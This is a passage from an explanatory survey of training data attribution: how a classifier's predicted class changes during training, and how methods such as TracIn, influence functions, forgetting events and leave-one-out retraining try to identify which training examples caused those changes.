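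Attribution methods divide credit among such examples differently. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, point out that the ideal version of TracIn gives more credit to whichever example came first. Here, B gets 0.250 and its identical copy, which came later, gets 0.213. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that the checkpoint version gives identical examples identical scores. According to Guu and colleagues, influence functions split the credit evenly, so 100 examples that teach something essential could each rank below one example that teaches something minor but unique.

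*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) examines a simplified setting in which training examples form groups and any one member provides its group's full value. If every group has at least two members, every example's leave-one-out score is zero. The Shapley value, the game-theory rule behind *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, instead divides each group's value equally among its members.

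Partial replacement is probably more common than exact duplication, and the original five steps contain a case of it. The first use of A raised the margin by 0.323, but skipping only that step lowers the final margin by 0.280, mostly because the second use of A then raises the margin by more. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* derives the same effect for larger models. For example, an early document about quantum computing has less influence on the finished model if many similar documents follow it.

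This also makes it risky to add up the effects of separate omissions. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) add up the estimated effects of skipping each step in a stage of training to estimate how the model would have behaved without the whole stage. In the five-step example, skipping only A's first use lowers the final margin by 0.280 and skipping only its second lowers it by 0.296, a total of 0.576. Skipping both lowers it by 0.612, because neither use is then there to make up for the loss of the other.

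Repetition also makes attribution harder in practice. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, and checked whether attribution methods could find the documents that had taught each one. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share found by a method called TRAK fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Much of this problem seems fixable. Yu and colleagues found that the evidence in each document was concentrated in a few words, and that standard methods diluted it by averaging. Scoring only the most relevant words, with a measure that doesn't shrink when the model is confident, raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods and datasets. Even finding all 50 documents, though, would not show that the model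 needed any particular one.

### What sparse checkpoints miss

Suppose the developer saved checkpoints only at steps 0, 2 and 5. The margins are −0.600, −0.027 and +0.223, and the predictions are "dog", "dog" and "cat". The analyst sees one class change instead of three, and cannot tell that the classifier had already switched to "cat" at step 3 or that D reversed that change.

Checkpoints at steps 0, 3 and 5 are more misleading. They predict "dog", "cat" and "cat", so the prediction seems to have settled by step 3. An analyst would look for the last class change among A's first use, B and C, and would never examine the step where it happened. With two classes, unseen changes between checkpoints always come in pairs, because an odd number would leave the class different at the end of the interval. Two checkpoints that agree are therefore weak evidence that the class didn't change between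 them.

In practice, gaps between checkpoints are much longer than two or three steps. The Pythia language models have 154 public checkpoints each, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026). Many are from early in training, and the rest are 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000. Even researchers who control the training run may not check every step. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) checked each training example only when it appeared in a batch, because checking all of them at every update would have taken too much computation. They describe their counts of changes from right to wrong as lower bounds.

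How much this matters depends on what the analyst is looking for. *Loss Knows Best* (2026) uses the history of the loss to find wrong labels in videos. On one dataset, its score for ranking wrong labels above correct ones was 92.0 out of 100 with every checkpoint, 89.1 with every second one and 85.7 with every tenth. Wrong labels often cause disagreement that lasts for much of training, so a few checkpoints can reveal it. Errors in the order of events needed denser checkpoints. A class change that reverses one step later, like the one at C, is harder still to detect.

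The usual advice for choosing checkpoints isn't designed for class changes. According to the 2022 survey, a few checkpoints from periods when the tracked input's loss changes a lot generally work better than a larger number at even intervals. Garima and colleagues found much the same. In the five-step example, this rule would favour the steps that used A and B over the step that used C, where the class first changed, because that step moved the margin least.

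An analyst who can repeat the training run would do better to take measurements in the first run and save weights in the second. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) first records measurements such as loss and accuracy every 100 steps, without saving any weights. It then trains again from the same random seed, saves the weights only at selected steps, and stops if they don't match a fingerprint from the first run. Accuracy in its runs sometimes fell back below 95% long after first passing it, so a run could cross that threshold more than once. For a class change, the first run could record the tracked input's margin at every step, which takes one extra prediction per step and almost no storage. If only a few checkpoints are available, the analyst should replay the intervals where the margin is close to zero at either end, even if the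 class is the same at both. In the example, the margin of +0.022 at step 3 would be a good reason to replay steps 4 and 5.

### Using the class change as an index

These problems are serious for an explanation that lists only the examples present at class changes. A better explanation reports the whole margin history and each example's summed contribution, and uses the class changes to pick out the steps worth inspecting. In the five-step case, it would give the margins from −0.600 to +0.223 and the totals for A (+0.619), B (+0.250), C (+0.049) and D (−0.094). The reader could see that A and B accounted for most of the increase in the margin, that C happened to come when the margin was just below zero, and that D briefly reversed the predicted class.

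Guu and colleagues also argue that a single score per example is not enough. Their method learns from earlier training runs to predict the tracked input's loss at every step of a new run, so a user can predict the effect of removing or reordering examples. For instance, it can represent an example that halves the remaining loss, which lowers the loss by 50 if the example comes first and the loss is 100, but by only 25 if it comes second and the loss is already down to 50. When they fine-tuned language models, its predictions had 75% less squared error than those of existing attribution methods. However, the method needs data from enough training steps to learn the effect of every example, which is a problem for large models that developers train only once.

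The summed contributions still don't measure dependence, although they come close in the five-step case. Subtracting A's total from the final margin gives −0.396, compared with −0.389 when training omits A, and subtraction predicts the right class for all four examples. In a deep network trained for thousands of steps, there are far more chances for an omission to change the effects of later examples. As a partial check on methods that estimate these later effects, Deng and colleagues derived a formula that predicts the size of each example's error from the original run alone. The rank correlation between predicted and real errors was between 0.83 and 0.89. An analyst could use the formula to decide which estimates to trust and which examples to test by retraining.

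## How predictions change class during ordinary training

A real network's predictions often change class several times during ordinary training, as in the five-step example, and multiple research groups have recorded these changes. The number and timing of the changes can help find wrong labels and unusual examples, and help predict whether the network's final answer is correct. They are much less useful for identifying which training example caused a change.

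### Forgetting events

Much of this research builds on the work of Toneva and colleagues. They record a forgetting event when the network's answer for a training example goes from right to wrong, and a learning event when it goes from wrong to right. They call a training example "unforgettable" if the network learns it and never misclassifies it again. Neither event covers a change from one wrong class to another.

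Toneva and colleagues trained a network five times, with different random seeds, on each of three datasets: the MNIST handwritten digits, the same digits with every image's pixels rearranged in the same way, and CIFAR-10. The share of training examples that were unforgettable in all five runs was 91.7% for the digits, 75.3% for the rearranged digits and 31.3% for CIFAR-10. These shares are probably too high, because the researchers checked each example only once per epoch.

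The unforgettable pictures in CIFAR-10 were easy to recognise, such as a plane against a clear sky, while the most forgotten ones were more ambiguous, such as a truck on a brown background. Wrong labels also led to forgetting. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels, the most forgotten examples were ones with changed labels, and none of the relabelled examples were unforgettable. The same images were forgotten far less often with their original labels.

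The number of forgetting events seems to depend more on the example than on chance. Counts from two runs with different seeds had an average correlation of 0.89. As a control, Toneva and colleagues replaced the training updates with shuffled versions, and no example then had more than two forgetting events.

Pache and van Rossum interpret frequent changes as a sign that an example stays close to the boundary between classes. But Toneva and colleagues found that the examples with the most forgetting events tended to be wrong by the widest margins once the network had forgotten them (the rank correlation was −0.74, with a negative sign because the margin is negative when the prediction is wrong). The margins of these examples seem to swing widely instead of staying near zero. The change at the step where a margin crosses zero may therefore be a small part of a much larger movement.

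### Rare, complex and mislabelled examples

A high count of forgetting events doesn't show why an example is hard. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) consider three possible reasons: the example may have a wrong label, belong to a rare group with only a few members in the dataset, or belong to a complex group that takes more data or a more complicated rule to learn.

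To tell these apart, they split the training set randomly into two halves. They train a network on the first half until it classifies every example there correctly, then continue training it on the second half alone. For each example in the first half, they record two times:

- The learning time is the epoch in the first phase after which the network always classifies the example correctly.
- The forgetting time is the epoch in the second phase after which the network never classifies it correctly.

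The learning time is the same as the time of the last class change, to the nearest epoch, because the network classifies every example correctly at the end of the first phase.

During the second phase, the network trains only on the second half of the data, so its predictions on the first half depend on what the second half contains. A horse mislabelled "plane" resembles many correctly labelled horses in the second half, and training on those soon changes its prediction back to "horse". A picture from a rare group resembles almost nothing in the second half, so its prediction drifts slowly. A complex example resembles correctly labelled examples in the second half, which keep its prediction from changing. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simplified linear model.

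They also tested it on images. To study complex examples, they mixed MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs and mislabelled 10% of each. Many correctly labelled photographs were learned as late as the mislabelled images, but forgetting times separated the two groups well. To study rare examples, they grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset, into 20 larger ones, each with subgroups of 32 to 500 images. Learning time depended strongly on subgroup size, while forgetting time hardly did. A late last class change can therefore indicate a wrong label, a rare kind of image or a complex image.

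Maini and colleagues then compared how well different measures found mislabelled examples in CIFAR-10 when 10% of its labels were wrong. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one, so guessing would score 0.5. Forgetting time scored 0.94, learning time 0.74 and the number of forgetting events 0.58. On CIFAR-100, the number of forgetting events scored 0.30, worse than guessing.

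This seems to conflict with Toneva and colleagues' finding that mislabelled examples have the most forgetting events. Maini and colleagues suggest that networks often learn mislabelled examples so late that little time remains to forget them. Training length may explain some of the disagreement, since Toneva and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, while Maini and colleagues trained for at most 100, stopping earlier if the network had classified every training example correctly for five epochs.

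Adding a second training phase doesn't always give better results. On CIFAR-100, counting the first-phase epochs in which the network classified an example correctly scored 0.90, slightly better than forgetting time at 0.87.

Learning times also varied a lot between runs, with a correlation of only 0.52 across random seeds, compared with 0.81 for forgetting times. This is a problem for any explanation built on the last class change, because much of that change's timing depends on the seed rather than the example.

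The second phase can also help indicate which features a network uses. Maini and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from planes. The examples it forgot earliest included planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones, which suggests that it relied on the background. Developers sometimes update a deployed model similarly, by training it further on new data, so forgetting times may also suggest which correct answers a new version would lose. However, the results depend on the step size. With very small steps, a network can learn the second half without forgetting the first, while very large steps can make it forget examples of every kind.

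### Learning paths

Counts and times leave out which classes a prediction passed through. Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, tracked the probability a network gave each class throughout training. They began with a three-class artificial problem where they could calculate the true probability of each class. Predictions for easy examples moved directly to their labels. For hard examples, whose labels were unlikely given their features, predictions first moved towards the true probabilities and then turned towards the label. Ren and colleagues call this a "zig-zag" path.

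They explain the turn with an early version of the one-step formula in Ren's later work. Suppose a picture of a truck has the label "car". In each epoch, the network trains once on this picture and on thousands of others. The pictures most similar to it are mostly trucks with the right label, so together they pull its prediction towards "truck". As the network learns them, their prediction gaps shrink and their pull weakens. The mislabelled picture still has a large gap, so the updates from training on it eventually outweigh theirs and move its prediction to "car". In a case like this, the last class change comes mainly from training on the tracked input itself, which can't happen for an input outside the training set.

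To test this on real images, Ren and colleagues changed the labels of 1,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. At the start of training, the network predicted the original class for about 10% of these images, as expected from guessing among ten classes. This rose to around 70% by the time a developer would normally stop training to avoid memorisation, then fell to zero as the network memorised the wrong labels. For most of these images, the network therefore predicted the correct class at an earlier checkpoint but not at the end of training.

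The predicted probabilities for hard images in CIFAR-10 fluctuated so much during training that the zig-zag became clear only after Ren and colleagues smoothed each path with a moving average. The smoothed predictions recovered the original class for more than 80% of the mislabelled images. A class change in the raw probabilities may therefore be a brief fluctuation rather than part of the zig-zag.

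Ren and colleagues also defined a zig-zag score. For each image, they add up the probability that the network gives each class over the whole of training, then take the highest total among the classes other than the label. The 1,000 mislabelled images had much higher scores than average. But the score ignores the order of the probabilities. If the network gives a rival class 60%, 30% and 10% at three successive checkpoints, the total is the same as for 10%, 30% and 60%, although the prediction moves away from that class in the first case and towards it in the second. A high score shows that a rival class was plausible for much of training, but not that the prediction changed direction.

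### Judging a single prediction from its history

Forgetting events and learning paths concern training examples, which come with labels. An analyst often wants to explain the prediction for a new input whose correct class nobody has recorded. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, used checkpoints to decide which new inputs a classifier should decline to answer. Their method is the weighted sum of disagreements that also appears in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. With T checkpoints, the score for an input x is:

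g(x) = Σ (t/T)ᵏ · aₜ(x), summed over checkpoints t

Here aₜ(x) is 1 if the class predicted at checkpoint t differs from the final class, and 0 otherwise. The weight (t/T)ᵏ makes late disagreements count more. With k = 2 and 100 checkpoints, a disagreement at checkpoint 20 adds 0.04 to the score, and one at checkpoint 90 adds 0.81. The classifier returns no prediction when the score is above a chosen threshold. Computing the score requires no gradients, no training data and no label for the input.

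Rabanser and colleagues trained networks on four sets of photographs and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. They compared their score with the finished network's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its predicted class. They also compared it with an ensemble, a group of ten networks trained separately. For Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photographs, the accuracy on the inputs that the classifier did answer was:

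| Share of inputs answered | Confidence | Ensemble | Checkpoints | Ensemble and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77.6% | 77.6% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| 90% | 83.0% | 83.7% | 83.3% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 89.3% | 89.7% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 97.1% |
| 10% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% |

When the classifier answered 80% of inputs, using checkpoints instead of confidence raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points across the four datasets. These gains are modest but good evidence that the training history contains information about a single prediction that the finished network's confidence does not. The ensemble did about as well overall without intermediate checkpoints, so a training history isn't the only source of this information. Both methods probably measure how ambiguous an input is. The main advantage of checkpoints is that they require one training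 run instead of ten.

An artificial example helps explain why confidence can fail. Rabanser and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate two clouds of points. When the clouds overlapped heavily, the finished classifier was still very confident about most points, including many in the overlap. During training, however, the boundary between the classes had moved abruptly from step to step. The predicted class of points in the overlap kept changing, so the checkpoint score correctly marked them as unreliable.

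Rabanser and colleagues also tried a score based only on the last checkpoint that disagreed with the final class, which marks the last class change. The weighted sum, which uses the whole record, was a more robust guide to a prediction's reliability. They had expected this because the exact time of the last disagreement varies a lot between training runs, which fits the low correlation between learning times that Maini and colleagues found.

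The method gave good results with 25 to 50 checkpoints, and 10 were enough when the classifier had to answer at least half to two thirds of inputs. More checkpoints helped mainly when the classifier could decline most inputs. Estimating how unstable a prediction was takes far fewer checkpoints than finding the step where it changed.

*Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, shows the history of the predicted class during training for individual photographs of house numbers. The predicted class stayed mostly constant for two clear digits but kept changing for two ambiguous ones. However, Rabanser and colleagues note that a prediction can be correct even if the earlier ones never settled, and that predictions can settle on the wrong class. A stable history would then make a mistake look trustworthy.

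### Why predictions swing back and forth

A prediction can keep changing even when every training step uses the same examples. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 using the whole training set at every step. They looked for the images whose loss rose or fell the most from one step to the next. Many of these images belonged to pairs of groups that shared a prominent feature but had different labels. For example, one pair consisted of planes and non-planes against a blue sky, and another consisted of cars and trucks with visible wheels and headlights.

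Rosenfeld and Risteski call these features "opposing signals", because a change that lowers the loss for one group raises it for the other. Their explanation has four stages:

1. Early in training, the network has not learned the subtle features that distinguish a plane from a bird. The colour of the sky is a quick way to reduce the loss, so the network comes to rely on it.
2. A step that strengthens the link between sky and "plane" helps the planes and harms the birds. The birds then have larger gradients, so the next step pushes the other way.
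3. The network becomes more sensitive to the feature as training continues. Each step overshoots the balance between the two groups, and the swings grow.
4. Eventually the loss on these images becomes so large that the overall loss jumps. The network may then rely less on the feature, or the weights may move to a quite different region.

To test this account, Rosenfeld and Risteski gave the network a plain block of sky colour at each step of training. The class probabilities it predicted swung back and forth, mainly towards and away from "plane". Its prediction for a photograph of a truck with prominent wheels and headlights could swing between "car" and "truck" in the same way.

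The training examples are only part of the cause of a class change. When Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a network with a very small step size, the swings did not appear, and the network's response to the opposing features kept growing. A ranking of training examples can't show that a smaller step size would have prevented a class change. Overshooting also makes the first-order formula less reliable.

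Most of these experiments used the whole training set at each step, which is rare in practice. With ordinary batches of 128 images, the paired groups still showed large swings, but they didn't reverse at every step or always move in opposite directions. In both settings, the loss rose for about half of the training examples at any step, so a step often moves a prediction away from the correct class. Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted the images into groups by eye and gave no exact definition of an opposing signal, so an analyst would find it hard to establish whether a particular class change was an instance of one.

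Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Training Dynamics in Neural Networks via Inter-Sample Influence Graphs*, describe training as a tug-of-war among examples, which they try to measure with influence graphs. Each arrow from one training example to another is weighted by how much training on the first changes the loss on the second. They estimate these weights by simulating updates on different batches during training and measuring how the loss changes. A summary measure based on the average effect correlates strongly with test accuracy when some labels are wrong, and the graphs go through distinct phases during training.

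Tai and colleagues simulate updates to estimate what training on an example would do at a given point in training, rather than only recording what happened. A graph of these estimates could suggest which examples push a prediction in opposite directions. To explain a class change, though, an analyst would need arrows from training examples to the tracked input, weighted by each example's effect on the margin between the old and new classes instead of its effect on the loss.

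### Why a record of changes does not identify the cause

An analyst who knows only that the predicted class for a photograph changed from "car" to "truck" between one step and the next can't tell whether one training image moved the margin a long way, fifty each moved it slightly, or the step overshot the balance between two opposing groups of images. Knowing the exact step helps narrow down the possible causes when training uses small batches, but not when every step uses the whole training set.

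The researchers changed examples' labels and compared the results, which showed that giving an example the wrong label causes its own prediction to become less stable. But these experiments don't identify which other examples moved the prediction away from that label.

Toneva and colleagues took 5,000 unforgettable and 5,000 forgettable images from CIFAR-10 and trained a network on one group at a time, switching every 20 epochs. Training on only the forgettable images slightly reduced the network's accuracy on the unforgettable ones, while training on only the unforgettable images reduced its accuracy on the forgettable ones much more. The researchers could attribute these losses to training on one group without the other, but each group contained thousands of images. Testing whether a class change depended on a particular image would require leave-one-out retraining.

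## Experiments that remove training examples and retrain

In leave-one-out retraining, researchers can remove an example from a single step, a stretch of training or the whole run. They can also keep or change the random seed and the order of the batches. These choices can change the result.

### Changing one row of one batch

One unusually well-controlled experiment of this kind used paired runs in which a language model learned a passage and then lost it. Speck and Shepard trained 32 copies of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, with four versions of training for each of eight random seeds. The versions differed only in one row of the batch at step 200, so any later difference came from that row. In three versions, the row held a fixed text that included a 194-token passage: a paragraph about a real drummer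 who briefly replaced Ringo Starr in the Beatles, a paragraph about an invented Beatles pianist, or random characters. The fourth version, the "twin", kept the original row. Each run took almost ten hours.

For the two paragraphs, the average gap between a run's training loss and its twin's stayed below 0.001 until step 220. It then grew to about 0.01 by step 300 and shrank to about 0.0015 by the end. The two runs' weights kept moving apart for much longer. For the invented pianist, the distance was 1.4 at step 249, 220 at step 5,049 and 237 at the end. Across all the pairs, the final distance was 44% of the distance between runs with different seeds.

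The passage's content had almost no effect on this drift. At every checkpoint Speck and Shepard measured, the three passages produced distances within 2% of one another, even though one was gibberish. The drift changed the models' behaviour much less than the distances suggest. Speck and Shepard blended the weights of two finished models in different proportions and measured how much the loss rose in the blends. It rose by 4.93 for models with different seeds and by only 0.15 for a model and its twin. On this measure, they found no detectable difference between the real drummer and the invented pianist, which was their main planned comparison.

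These results complicate leave-one-out retraining, because removing any example starts a drift in the weights. If the tracked input's margin is close to zero, that drift could change its class whatever the example contained. Speck and Shepard found a similar effect in their data. At the end of training, one group of models differed from their twins by 0.052 in their loss on a passage they had never seen, and the difference had the same sign for all eight seeds. In a comparison with the twins, drift could therefore have looked like the effect of a passage, so Speck and Shepard compared models that had received one paragraph with models that had received the other.

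An analyst testing a class change could use this design by replacing the suspected image with several others, one at a time. Replaying only a few steps around the change should also help, since the drift took about twenty steps to become noticeable. However, Speck and Shepard tested only one model size and one injection step, so the drift may develop at a different speed with others.

### Influence scores change from run to run

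The paired runs kept the seed and the batch order fixed. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, studied what happens to influence scores when these vary. They trained small classifiers to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images, and the letters A and B, using about 800. They then retrained with different starting weights, a different data order or a different batch size. For each of 200 test images, they compared the influence scores that the training examples received in the two runs. The average rank correlations for the digits were:

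| Method | Different starting weights | Different data order | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracIn, measured at every step | 0.69 | 0.43 | not reported |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The top row is the most troubling because researchers often judge the other methods against leave-one-out retraining. The same training image could be among the most influential in one run and among the least influential in the next. This is probably partly because the task was easy. The classifiers were at least 95% accurate, so removing one image out of 1,000 would rarely change much, and the order of such small effects is mostly noise.

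The two versions of TracIn respond differently to a new data order because only the step-by-step one takes the order into account. That version's sensitivity to order isn't a defect for explaining a class change in one particular run, since accurate explanations of two different runs should differ.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard argue that a training example's influence on a test example is not fixed. TracIn attributes the whole change in loss at a step to the example used in that step, but the change also depends on the current weights, which earlier examples shaped. They therefore keep the calculation from the ideal version of TracIn but treat the result as a description of what the example did at one point in one run. On this view, an analyst can say that an image moved the photograph's prediction towards "truck" at step 4,000, but can't infer that the image has that effect in general.

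They also reject leave-one-out retraining as a standard, because the final difference in loss includes the removed example's indirect effects through later examples. This objection seems too strong. It is a good reason not to treat the difference as the example's direct effect, but anyone asking whether the prediction depended on the example wants the indirect effects included.

Their remedy is to average the scores over many runs with different starting weights and data orders. To test it, they trained two separate sets of 20 models and compared the averages. For checkpoint TracIn on the digits, the rank correlation rose from 0.75 between single models to 0.94 between averages. For leave-one-out retraining it rose only from 0.05 to 0.13, and on the letters it stayed at about zero.

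A stable score can still be wrong, so Karthikeyan and Søgaard also ran a test with a known cause. They added a small mark to 100 training images of 0 and labelled them "1", which trained the network to classify marked 0s as 1s. A good method should rank the marked training images as the most influential for a marked test image. With averaged scores, every method tested this way passed on the digits, but only the two versions of TracIn and a simple comparison of gradient directions passed on the letters. This is evidence that the scores can detect a real cause, although a hundred images with the same artificial mark are a much stronger cause than most ordinary predictions have.

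Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, replied that averaging is not enough, because an average can hide how much the effect varies. They trained networks ten times with and ten times without each training example and took the last five checkpoints of each run. They then tested whether the example's effect stood out from the noise, using the p-value, which is small when chance alone would rarely produce so large an effect. For a two-layer network trained on 150 handwritten digits, starting weights were the larger source of noise. The average p-value was 0.33 when they varied and 0.025 when only the batches varied. With only the batches varying, the average rose to 0.37 for a three-layer network and 0.79 for a vision transformer, a larger type of image classifier.

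Consistent effects were rare, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for the pairs of training and test examples that show them. They also found that the average scores from influence functions and two simpler gradient methods did not correlate with the results of leave-one-out retraining, but did correlate with the effect of taking one extra training step on the example. This suggests that gradient-based scores are better suited to measuring the immediate effect of training on an example than how much the finished network depends on it.

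### One run or the typical run

Biderman and colleagues warn against confusing two questions that underlie these disagreements. One is why a particular run produced a certain prediction, and the other is what training on the dataset usually produces. If a bank's network rejects someone's loan application, that person's complaint is about that particular network. A developer deciding which data to delete before training a new version needs to know about future runs, so the old network's seed is irrelevant.

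The timing of a class change depends heavily on the random seed, so a history of class changes from one run is suited to the applicant's question, but the developer would need histories from several runs.

For questions about a typical training run, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose treating each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. An example is influential if removing it changes that distribution. In a small artificial curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction for a test input the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A method that measures only the average would underrate the second point. For a classifier, removing such an example could leave the average margin almost unchanged and still affect how often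 a run ends with the photograph labelled "truck".

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that influence functions approximate the long-run effect of giving an example less weight throughout training. The proof doesn't need the usual assumption that the loss is bowl-shaped. This better justifies using influence functions for typical runs, but it doesn't guarantee that they are accurate for any particular run.

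*f-INE* (2025) similarly proposes defining influence by how easily one could distinguish models trained with an example from models trained without it. It warns that deleting data that had little influence in one run could unexpectedly harm performance in the next.

The standard test of attribution methods also concerns the typical run. It compares a method's predictions with the average outputs of networks retrained on random subsets of the data, usually with several seeds per subset. Eichin and colleagues used a version of this test. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured how much of the variation came from randomness in training. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the variance due to this randomness was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of subset. For two language models, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39.

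This noise lowers the score of even a perfect method. It divides the correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio and R is the number of runs per subset. On CIFAR-10, a perfect method would therefore score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. Vary and colleagues show how to estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. This reduces the number of retrainings needed to match the usual five-run score by a factor of two to five.

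Even a corrected score is weak evidence about a single run, because the test averages over seeds and batch orders, which help determine when the predicted class changed.

Researchers sometimes try to avoid retraining by comparing examples within one run, such as documents the model trained on and documents it didn't. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes two problems with this. The groups may differ in other ways, for example because developers removed duplicates from them differently. The model also uses the same weights for every document, so training on one changes how it handles the others.

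### The smallest set that reverses a prediction

Removing examples one at a time can miss the importance of examples that could replace one another. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, instead look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would reverse a prediction. They use classifiers with two classes and a threshold, usually a probability of 0.5. Their basic method has four steps:

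1. Use influence functions to estimate how removing each training example would change the predicted probability for the tracked input.
2. Sort the examples, starting with those whose removal would push the probability furthest towards the threshold.
3. Add up the estimated changes in that order until the total is large enough to cross the threshold.
4. Train again without the chosen examples to check that the prediction really reverses.

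A refined version then searches the first set for a smaller one. It estimates what the weights would be after the removal, recalculates the influences at those weights and repeats the search until it finds no smaller set. This took 2.3 passes on average and often made the sets much smaller. For essay grades predicted from word counts, the average size fell from 352 examples to 134.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression, a simple classifier for which influence functions work well. Its inputs were either word counts or features from BERT, a language model. The table gives percentages of all test examples, using the refined version:

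| Task | Word counts: set found | Word counts: prediction reversed | BERT: set found | BERT: prediction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78% | 78% | 79% | 72% |
| Essay grades | 12% | 11% | 9% | 8% |
| Emotions | 91% | 91% | 83% | 71% |
| Hate speech | 67% | 60% | 53% | 44% |
| Tweets | 99% | 91% | 90% | 68% |

Removing the set and retraining reversed the prediction at least 90% of the time with word counts and 76% to 91% of the time with BERT features. The method found few sets for the essays, but it may have missed some.

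Predictions close to the threshold tended to need fewer training examples removed to reverse them, but many confident predictions also needed only a few. The finished model's confidence can therefore be a poor guide to how much a prediction depends on a few examples. In one case, the classifier wrongly labelled a favourable film review as negative, and removing a single negative review from the training data would have reversed this. A person disputing the decision could point out that the two reviews had little in common except that both mentioned sex and drugs.

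This is strong evidence that the prediction depends on the removed examples, because retraining confirms the result, and the method needs no checkpoints. But the search doesn't guarantee the smallest set, and several different sets might each reverse the same prediction. The regularised logistic regression that Yang and colleagues used has a single best solution, so the seed and the order of training make no lasting difference. A deep network's predictions can depend on both, so removing the same set could reverse the prediction in one run but not in another.

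### When an example has its effect

A removal set doesn't show when in training its examples affected the prediction. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* estimates how the final model would change if training skipped an example at just one step. For Pythia-410M, a language model trained on 1% of its usual dataset, the estimated effects were very large at the start of training, fell quickly to a low level and then rose gradually towards the end. The early examples had a lasting effect because the first gradients are large. Later examples gained influence because fewer similar examples followed them.

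The researchers checked this pattern by selecting more useful batches only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000. This worked almost as well as selecting them throughout training. The result supports the claim that timing matters for the model's general performance, but it doesn't show that timing matters for single predictions.

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that the same training example can improve the model's performance on another example at one stage of training and worsen it at a later one. They track this change with the Bayesian influence function, which they can calculate at any checkpoint.

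The method considers many possible settings of the weights near a checkpoint, with settings that have a lower training loss being more probable. Giving a training example z more weight makes the settings with a low loss on z more probable still. If those settings also tend to have a low loss on another example x, the average loss on x falls. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so the effect is:

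BIF(z, x) = −Cov(ℓ(z, θ), ℓ(x, θ))

A negative value means that z helps with x, and a positive value means that z harms it. To estimate the covariance, Lee and colleagues start from a checkpoint and take many small training steps with random noise added, while a correction pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. They record the losses during these steps. Unlike ordinary influence functions, this method doesn't need an inverse Hessian or assume that training has finished.

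The formula also works with x's margin in place of its loss, though Lee and colleagues track losses. The score measures what giving z more weight would do at that checkpoint, even if training has not yet used z. A high score therefore doesn't prove that z contributed to an earlier change.

### Why influence should peak or reverse

Lee and colleagues predict that influence will change sharply when the model moves from one solution to another. Suppose the probable weights fall into two groups, an old solution with probability p and a new one with probability 1 − p. The covariance then splits into two parts:

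Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(x)) = average covariance within each solution + p(1 − p) · a · b

Here a is the difference between z's average losses under the two solutions, and b is the same difference for x. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when one solution is much more probable than the other, and largest when the two are equally probable. The second part therefore peaks in the middle of the transition and is largest for the examples whose losses differ most between the two solutions.

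In an invented example of a reversal, the covariance within each solution is 0.3, so z normally helps with x, but moving to the new solution lowers z's loss by 2 and raises x's loss by 1. When p is 0.9, the second part is 0.09 × 2 × (−1) = −0.18, so the total is 0.12 and z still helps. When p is 0.5, the second part is −0.5, so the total is −0.2 and z harms. The reversal can also be permanent if the covariance within the new solution differs from that within the old one.

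This reasoning applies to an idealised Bayesian learner. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its connection to ordinary training is an open theoretical problem, so the predictions need testing.

### How "dog" helps and then harms "sparrow"

The first test used a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. These form a hierarchy in which animals differ from plants, mammals from birds, and the dog from the cat. Such a network learns the broadest distinction first because it accounts for the most variation in the data.

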